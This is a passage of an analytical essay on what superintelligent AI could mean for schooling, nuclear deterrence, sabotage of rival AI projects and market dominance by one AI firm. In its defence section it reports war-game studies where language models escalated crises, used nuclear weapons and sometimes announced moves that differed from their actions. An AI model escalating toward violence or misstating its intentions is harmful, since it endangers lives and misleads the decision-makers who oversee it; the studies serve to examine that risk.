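About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than even the quickest pupils without AI, scored highly on it and then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results, which suggests that the harm comes from skipping the work. *the 50 percent problem* argues that such users are too rare for this to be very reassuring. It cites figures from Strömberg showing that, more than five months after starting with AI, only four pupils ever spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment.

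*Argus* (2026) found a similar pattern in university data. It scored students' homework for signs of AI use. Students with the fewest signs averaged 73.6% in their exams, and those with the most averaged 42.5%. Weak students may rely on AI more, so this correlation can't show how much AI lowered anyone's marks.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that uncontrolled use of this kind could outweigh the gains from controlled programmes like the one in Nigeria. That is plausible, because a school would need a very good AI tutor to make up for even a quarter of the loss measured in China.

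### Why the same tool helps and harms

Practice explains most of the split in the results. Pupils remember a method better when they recall it and apply it to a new problem than when they read the solution. Teachers set homework to make pupils do this, so an AI system that supplies the answers defeats the purpose, even when the answers are correct.

In a trial, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although chance could explain that smaller lead.

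Most of the students who used ChatGPT had it explain things. About six had it write the essay, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. When they wrote another essay without AI a week later, the advantage had vanished. This comparison is weak by itself because the group was so small and its members had chosen to use ChatGPT that way.

Experiments that steer people towards one use or the other are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, students learned more, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, when the tool withheld answers, or when the researchers guided its use or made students take notes. In the other two, the guidance made no clear difference.

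Students can't easily tell whether AI is helping them learn. The undergraduates who had studied without ChatGPT guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9. Homework marks mislead teachers too, because they rise even when students are learning less.

### What greater intelligence would add

On present evidence, greater intelligence seems to improve tutoring only a little. In *StudentBench*, a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human tutors for about seven cents a session. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21 a session and produced roughly the same gain as a model 20 times cheaper. An hour may be too short for a brilliant tutor to produce a larger gain, and the study tested each model separately without correcting for the number of tests. Still, if intelligence were what limited tutoring, the much more capable and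 expensive models should have produced at least somewhat larger gains.

A tutor needs to know only so much about quadratic equations to teach them. A superintelligent tutor might identify a misunderstanding from a single wrong answer, or remember every mistake a child had made since the age of five. But the child would still have to practise, which takes about as long as it ever did.

Children also have to want to keep working. In the British trial, the human tutors made 44.3% of their edits to change the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described children who had the right answer and just wanted to leave. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. Some of these problems are easy to fix, such as LearnLM's inability to greet a returning pupil by name because it had no record of earlier sessions.

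Getting pupils to open the program at all is harder. *Teaching with Gemini* notes that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays at around 5%. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the AI classes completed the intended 12 hours, but a teacher had scheduled the sessions and was in the room. A ten-year-old with a tablet needs an adult nearby, however good the software's explanations are. Many children also work hard for a teacher because they trust her and don't want to let her down, and it is unclear whether they would feel the same about software.

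The pupils in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics gained most. If the average effect applies to an average pupil, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below gained almost nothing, about 0.06. Google's researchers suspect that motivation and poor reading hold the weaker pupils back, and write that better accuracy, explanations and personalisation won't be enough to help these pupils. That view deserves some weight because Google sells the AI.

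One option is to give AI the work that doesn't depend on a teacher's relationship with pupils. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that AI aides could take over marking and record-keeping, so that teachers have more time with pupils.

A far better tutor might also be far better at motivating students. Good teachers do this constantly, and there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't learn to. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* gives some support for this. It compared giving students practice problems in an order chosen for each of them with giving everyone the same fixed order. The personalized order raised scores on a written exam by 0.15 standard deviations, apparently because students engaged more. Teachers in Sierra Leone said pupils rushed to the AI lessons, though eight weeks is not long enough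 for the novelty to wear off. In the trial at 19 universities, however, learning improved with no measurable change in engagement.

The argument is also weak because a system that understands what holds a child's attention could design games and videos that compete with the tutor for the child's evenings. Such a system would also be better at doing homework. In a model that Contractor and Reyes built to explain their results, students have the machine write an essay when its version is good enough compared with their own. A more intelligent machine would meet that standard for more students, including the best ones.

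Schools can respond by moving practice into supervised rooms and counting homework less towards grades. Schools may already be doing something like this in China, where the estimated loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. For the next few years, such arrangements will probably affect what children learn more than the tutor's intelligence does.

### What school is for if expertise earns less

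All these trials measure success by exam scores, which is reasonable as long as high scores lead to skills that employers pay for. If superintelligent systems lower the pay for human expertise, part of the reason for going to school disappears, though school also serves several other purposes.

Education's role in teaching job skills would weaken most. Few people would spend six years learning to do something that a machine does better for a few cents. Basic skills would keep their value, because a person who reads badly can't make much use of an AI system. Some people, such as doctors who supervise diagnostic software, would also have to learn subjects deeply enough to notice when a machine was wrong.

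Students could start to lose this motive early. Contractor and Reyes point out that students delegate more when they place less value on learning, and that part of this value is what a skill will earn. A fifteen-year-old who expects AI to remove the reward for knowing chemistry has little reason to do the homework herself, especially when AI can do it for her.

Selection for jobs is harder to predict. Economists have argued since the 1970s that a degree raises earnings partly because it signals that the holder was already able and persistent. China's university entrance exam does this sorting openly, since it alone decides who gets a place. If few good jobs were left, exams would eventually matter less. Before then, competition for the remaining jobs could become fiercer, and supervised exams would count for more because coursework no longer shows who did the work.

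School would remain just as useful for socialisation, which depends on other children. Pupils learn there to share, wait their turn and get along with people they would not have chosen. A child who studied alone with a perfect tutor would miss this, so parents would have to arrange it some other way.

The case for teaching citizenship would get stronger. Voters would have to judge how governments and companies used systems that few voters understood, so they would need some history and some practice arguing with people who disagree. Higher salaries have never been the main reason for teaching citizenship, so falling salaries would not undermine the case for it.

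Childcare is the least discussed function of school, though the Covid closures made it obvious. The need for it would shrink only if parents worked much less, and even then many would want a safe place for their children during the day. Schools would therefore probably survive even if they stopped being the main route to a good income. The school day could become an hour or two of tutoring, with the rest for sport, music and projects.

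### Who would decide what children learn

If one company's tutor taught most children, that company would influence what a generation knew and how it learned to think. No trial has tested this, but some details of the trials are relevant.

*StudentBench* counted six teaching habits, such as asking the student to explain something. Models from the same developer were so similar that the ranges for different developers did not overlap. A company's training choices therefore seem to shape how its tutors teach, even when the company has no particular pupil or lesson in mind. The study covered exam preparation, so its results don't show how the models would explain a war or an election.

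Companies can also change the tutor whenever they like. About two-thirds of the way through the trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro in every AI class. The new model may well have been better, but neither the teachers nor the ministry had chosen it. According to *the 50 percent problem*, AI companies in China switch off their products entirely during the main exam periods. This is a sensible measure against cheating, but it also shows that a handful of firms can withdraw a tool most pupils rely on.

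Governments have long controlled textbooks, often badly, but every pupil gets the same book, and a parent can read it and complain. An AI tutor gives each child a different lesson in private. The 871 pupils in the Sierra Leone AI classes exchanged more than 113,000 messages with Gemini in about two months, far more than their teachers could have read. A slight slant, repeated across millions of such conversations, would be hard for anyone outside the company running the tutor to detect.

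The low cost of tutoring makes a monopoly easier to avoid. At seven cents a session, 200 sessions a year would cost about $13 per pupil in computing. Because Gemma is an open-weight model, a ministry could run it on its own machines, keep the same version for a school year and let outside researchers test it. The courses at the 19 universities suggest that teachers can keep control of the lesson by setting the tasks and the rules for giving help, even when a company supplies the model.

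A company could still make schools dependent on it through its records of each child's learning. After ten years, those records would show which explanations had worked for each child and which mistakes kept coming back, and a rival's tutor would have to start without them. Parents would be reluctant to switch even if they disliked what the tutor taught. A legal right to move a child's record to another tutor would make switching easier, much as being able to keep a phone number makes it easier to change networks.

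## Defence: could superintelligence undo nuclear deterrence?

In defence, unlike in medicine and teaching, an opponent tries to make the system fail, for example by building decoys. Military strength is also relative, so a small lead over a rival can matter more than a large improvement on one's own past performance. The most serious claim about superintelligence in defence is that it would let one country disarm all the others, including those with nuclear weapons.

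### Which military jobs would change first

Cyber operations would probably change first, because hacking is digital work with quick feedback, and AI models can already take over a weakly defended simulated network.

Intelligence analysis would follow soon after hacking, because satellites and intercepts already produce more data than analysts can read. The Maven system combines such data and marks possible targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 American soldiers using it could match the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Analysis would come after hacking because its results are harder to check. An analyst who labels a building a command post may never learn whether it was one, and the enemy plants false evidence.

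American forces also use general-purpose models. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Anthropic's Claude supported operations in Iran even while the Pentagon was in dispute with the company, but he doesn't say what Claude did. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, in December 2025.

Planning and logistics are also mostly desk work, and the American military has used AI software to schedule transport since the 1991 Gulf War. A superintelligent planner could compare thousands of plans overnight. But nobody can test a war plan against the real enemy beforehand, and a loaded ship still takes more than a week to cross the Pacific.

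AI control of drones would take longer, although machines already fly very well. In 2023 an AI pilot called Swift beat human champions at drone racing. On the battlefield, jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that software that steers the drone over the last stretch raises the share of hits from 10–20% to 70–80%. A more intelligent pilot could add little, because the share can't exceed 100%. Armies would still need factories to build millions of drones, and commanders would want to spend a long time testing any weapon that could hit their own soldiers.

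New weapons would probably come last, because someone has to build and test them after the design is finished. The F-35 fighter took nearly 14 years to go from its main development contract to its first combat-ready squadron. Simpler weapons can change much faster. Both sides in Ukraine, for example, modify drones within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could plausibly lead rapidly to weapons that threaten even the US military. The speed would depend largely on how much of the work takes place in factories and on test ranges.

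### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, sort the dangers of artificial general intelligence into five problems. Such a system would roughly match people at most intellectual work, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. Mitre (2025) summarised the list for a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

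The first problem is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding software flaws that it could disable an enemy's defences in one cyber strike. The second is a slower shift in national power, as armies adopt AI widely and old contests, such as the one between hiding forces and finding them, start to favour one side. The other three are AI that teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons, AI that acts independently in the world, and instability caused by the race to build AI.

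Mitre stresses in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that solving one problem can worsen another. For example, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon first makes the race more dangerous. If it gives everyone the best models to prevent a monopoly, it also helps amateurs who want to build weapons of mass destruction.

Rivals would have time to respond to a slow shift in power, but not to a wonder weapon. RAND researchers have argued that a country that is not first to develop advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends on something like a wonder weapon, and a rival's nuclear arsenal would be the hardest thing for such a weapon to overcome.

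### What a second strike requires

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. As long as both sides have one, striking first is suicidal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in Foreign Affairs in 2025 whether AI could take this capability away. They discussed the details on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. An attacker could try to destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links between leaders and their weapons, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They think all three would remain very hard, as long as rivals have time to respond.

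### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could combine faint clues to a submarine's location from sonar, from magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and from satellite radar that may pick up a wake. But software can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded. If one underwater sensor could reliably hear a submarine 5 km away, which is only a guess, covering 30 million square miles of ocean would take about a million sensors. Some would be in waters where the submarine's owner could remove them. The owner can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets.

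Winter-Levy cites an estimate by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. He also points out that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters. This made the Soviet submarines more vulnerable, but the US could never have destroyed them all.

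*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large AI lead could afford the sensors needed to track submarines. Pimpale imagines dense constellations of satellites carrying radar and lasers, with underwater drones to follow the submarines they find, because satellites would give only temporary positions. He says that certain lasers could detect submarines down to 200 metres. That seems optimistic for a satellite, since aircraft that map the seabed with lasers usually reach only tens of metres, even in clear water.

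AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States has large stocks of satellite images to search, and China parades its launchers in public, so developers have pictures to train on. But a launcher keeps moving after the satellite has passed. At 60 km/h, it could be anywhere within 30 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only a ninth as large. Roads and terrain reduce both figures, but faster detection helps, and so do faster missiles. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes.

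Superintelligence would help an attacker most in finding mobile missile launchers, but the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hide launchers under netting, build decoys, move the launchers faster or, in a crisis, destroy some of the satellites that track them.

### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and communication links. Hacking is the most plausible method of attack, and Winter-Levy considers it the hardest part to assess. AI could find flaws that nobody knows about, but it could also help defenders repair them.

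The attacker would also have to trust malware it had never tested on the real network, because a test could look like the start of a war. Some parts of the system don't depend on software. A few command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack could still give the attacker time to find submarines and launchers, which may be more useful than trying to disable the whole arsenal.

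Missile defence has to track hundreds of objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in less than 30 minutes. Better software would help with the tracking and sorting, though rivals can disguise their missile tests so that the software is trained on misleading data. Cost is the larger problem. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

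Pimpale argues mainly that AI could make it cheaper to intercept a missile than to build one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can always overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal.

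Even a tenfold fall in costs would be large. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where production, including assembly and materials, takes 31% to 51% of spending and the rest goes on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all the non-production work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by about 68% to 80%. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment, because secrecy and paperwork add so much to its price. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which would stop being true once the rival had good AI of its own.

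### How certain an attacker has to be

Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the chances are independent. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99^110, or about 33%. At 99.9% for each, it is only about 90%, and a single surviving submarine may carry 200 warheads. If the same weakness affected every search, total success would be more likely, but a failure could leave dozens of the 110 intact instead of one.

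Experts disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists say that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be unbearable, so destroying the other nine-tenths would achieve little. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that is right, AI could change what a president is willing to threaten well before a perfect strike is possible. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral barrier to using them.

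Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk a first strike based on a computer's assessment that every enemy weapon had been found. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Superior technology also doesn't guarantee obedience, as the Taliban showed. These are good reasons to expect hesitation, but a rival can't safely rely on it.

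They are less confident if AI improves from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. The outcome would then depend on whether the leader gains an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals can see new satellites and interceptors, which take years to build, but they could not see a sudden improvement in how well the leader reads existing satellite images. They might therefore not know that their launchers had become easy to find. This is the most worrying way to gain a temporary advantage, though it would do little to expose submarines.

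Deterrence can survive and still become more dangerous. A country that fears that its nuclear weapons are vulnerable may build more of them, plan to launch at the first warning, or let junior officers decide to fire. All of these make an accidental war more likely, and countries could take these steps as soon as they believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's AI was a threat.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

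The same fear gives countries a reason to stop a rival's AI before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) base a policy on this incentive. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that might give a rival sole control of a superintelligent system, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

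The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but this sabotage would come while the rival was still doing research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War.

The threat of sabotage works only if each side can see what the other is building, damage it, and make the threat believable, and if there is a recognisable red line, a step that would trigger sabotage. Critics have disputed all four premises.

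Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could count chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, and attack because it took chips China was stockpiling for an ordinary cloud service as evidence of a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the problem through inspections and other checks. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but it still depends on solving it, and some of the inspection technology doesn't exist yet.

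The best supported premise today is that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that the chip supply is fragile, and that most AI companies have poor security. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that a country can rebuild a data centre or spread training over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think such protection would take enough time and effort to make the developer less competitive. Weak security that lets a rival government interfere with a model may also let criminals steal it.

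The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and that governments would accept sabotage as self-defence once they understood the stakes. At present, though, bombing a data centre would be an illegal and extraordinary response to training a model, which is legal and normal.

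A believable threat of sabotage might still fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Even if sabotage would succeed nine times out of ten, a country that keeps racing has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which it would give up by stopping. The threat therefore deters only if sabotage brings additional harm or the rival stops too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a racing country to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. That is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a race, but not that it could prevent one.

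Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing a red line at fully automated AI research, in which machines design their successors without people. Wildeford and Delaney think a country could approach such a line in small steps. A laboratory might hand a quarter of its research to machines, then half, then nine-tenths, without any single step looking like an attack. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), worries that the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that vague lines can work. For example, nobody has publicly specified which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

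MAIM is also less necessary if second-strike forces remain safe, because a country with superintelligence could not then simply dominate a nuclear-armed rival. But a government that mistakenly feared domination could start the sabotage anyway. Two RAND proposals are meant to reduce that fear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the country's AI industry more resilient, an idea they take from the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A country that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack the winner, although mutual restraint would again require a way for each side to check that the other was keeping its word.

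### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may also ask AI systems what to do in a crisis. Researchers have tested how models behave when they make the decisions themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 days, with the same language model running all eight in each simulation. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

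Newer models still escalated in simulated crises. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of 21 simulated nuclear crises played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced their intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end, but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

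These results don't give the probability that a model would recommend nuclear war to a real president. The models played games in which nobody could die, choosing from actions the researchers had set. Neither study had people play the same games for comparison. People can also escalate in war games. Proud Prophet, an American exercise in 1983, ended in a full nuclear exchange.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on many broad choices but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the task. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. The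 simulated discussions were also unrealistically harmonious, which is a serious fault if a leader wants to hear the case against a plan.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about the models' reliability than about their aggression. If a deadline or a change in the instructions can alter a model's advice, a leader who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell how much either one affected it. Future systems may reason much better, but their mistaken advice would also be more persuasive.

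The usual safeguard is to keep a human "in the loop" to make the final decision. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, considers this necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have not agreed how to define or enforce it. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, three nuclear powers are building AI into their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing what human control means in practice. A president with only a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may be legally in control but unable to check it.

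The Foreign Affairs essay argues that people should keep control of early warning until engineers have stopped models from inventing facts and relying on false data. A superintelligent system might make far fewer of these mistakes than a tired officer. That would be hard to prove, because engineers can test a warning system on plenty of false alarms but have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack.

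## One firm ahead of the rest: economic power

A company can profit from a capability lead, which is how far its best AI system is ahead of its rivals'. If its system does an engineer's work better and more cheaply than any other, customers will choose it, and their money will pay for the chips and researchers needed to produce the next one. Whether one firm could dominate the economy this way depends on how much it costs rivals to catch up and how fast the leader improves its system in the meantime.

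### Why the market could end up with one winner

Developers spend a great deal to train a model and very little each time someone uses it. Suppose training costs $4 billion. A firm with 400 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a firm with 40 million has to recover $100. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

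The cost of entry is also rising. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a long-run trend of such spending roughly tripling every year. If the trend has held, a leading model in 2026 costs about $3.8 billion to train. By 2031 it would cost over $1 trillion, more than any company's annual revenue today, so the trend will probably slow before then.

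Money doesn't help a newcomer if another firm has already bought the chips it needs. In February 2024, analysts at the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. A leading AI firm that books much of the supply can slow its rivals down. But a shortage also helps those rivals, because a leader without enough chips to serve every customer has to leave some to them.

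Conversations with users provide training data, so a popular model can improve faster than an unpopular one. Vipra and Korinek thought this effect minor in 2023. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates markets where the effect is stronger or weaker, to find out when a single winner replaces a group of competitors. We can't tell from the simulation how close the real market is to that point. Much of the most useful data, such as a manufacturer's production records, belongs to customers, who can take it to another supplier.

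Vipra and Korinek thought that if models learned to improve themselves, even incrementally, firms that invested heavily enough could make an early lead durable.

### What three months are worth

One common measure of a model's capability is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. On recent estimates, this length doubles about every four months, so a three-month lead multiplies it by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If the rival's system can manage ten-hour jobs, the leader's can manage 17-hour jobs. Customers would pay something for that, but they could often split the longer job in two and use the rival's cheaper system.

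If AI systems take over the research and progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead will equal 30 months of progress at the earlier rate. The leader's system could then do jobs 2^(30/4), or about 180, times as long as the rival's. When the rival's system can do ten-hour jobs, the leader's could do jobs of 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person.

| Lead | Present pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
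|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 181 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 12 months | 8 | 512 | about 1.1 billion |

The figure of 1.1 billion is not a serious forecast. It shows what happens when a calculation assumes that doublings continue without limit.

The example also assumes that the rival stays three months behind and automates research three months after the leader does. If the rival never automates research, the gap keeps widening. But if imitation also became ten times faster, perhaps because the rival's AI could work out what the leader had done, the lead would shrink to about nine days and be worth 1.7 again. Theft of the leader's model could close the gap overnight.

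A shortage of computing power could slow the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Even AI researchers that work around the clock would have to wait for experiments to finish. By the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI can accelerate at least 90% of the work.

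Easy improvements also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think such agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements have a hard limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If the tenfold pace lasted only one of the three months, the lead would be worth 8 instead of 180.

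### How much AI speeds up AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, until 2023 the company's staff wrote code much as people did at any other technology company. They then started copying short snippets from chatbots, and now they use agents that write entire files. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

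Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is about what the bottleneck formula predicts. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the research instantly. The comparison is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

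OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on agents. It rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be about $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. This spending is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it doesn't measure progress.

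Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and fellow economists tried to estimate whether this loop would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing.

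They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimated that the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had said that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. That works out at 9% a point. A rate of 15% would have required the engineers to become about nine times as productive.

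Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger. The index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the leader's research would be about 35% more productive than its rival's, which is useful but far from decisive.

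Both the 9% and the 15% are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% a point. But the 15% threshold could also be too high, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and another estimate in the same paper is ten times. With everything else unchanged, the higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

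In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, two of the economists say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It might also be hard to predict. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

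A tenfold acceleration is an extreme case. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a 2025 survey, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, would be growing even three times as fast by 2029. However, advances in AI have repeatedly come earlier than forecasters expected.

### Rivals keep catching up

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their account of the market within 14 months. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. When users compared the two best models' answers, with no fixed set of questions, the leader won only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

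The lead still passes from one firm to another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in early September 2026 on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both.

Competition has pushed prices down. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra report that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. At the present pace, that lead makes the closed models about twice as capable, but companies can charge only a limited premium for them because anyone can download an open-weight model for free.

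In *Plural AI* (2026), Naam, a computer scientist and investor who spent 13 years at Microsoft, argues that this competition can last. He points out that language models lack the network effects that tied people to an operating system. A customer can send the same request to another company's model with almost no effort or expense. He thinks competition among several closed models already makes monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. He would also like people to use one company's AI systems to check another's.

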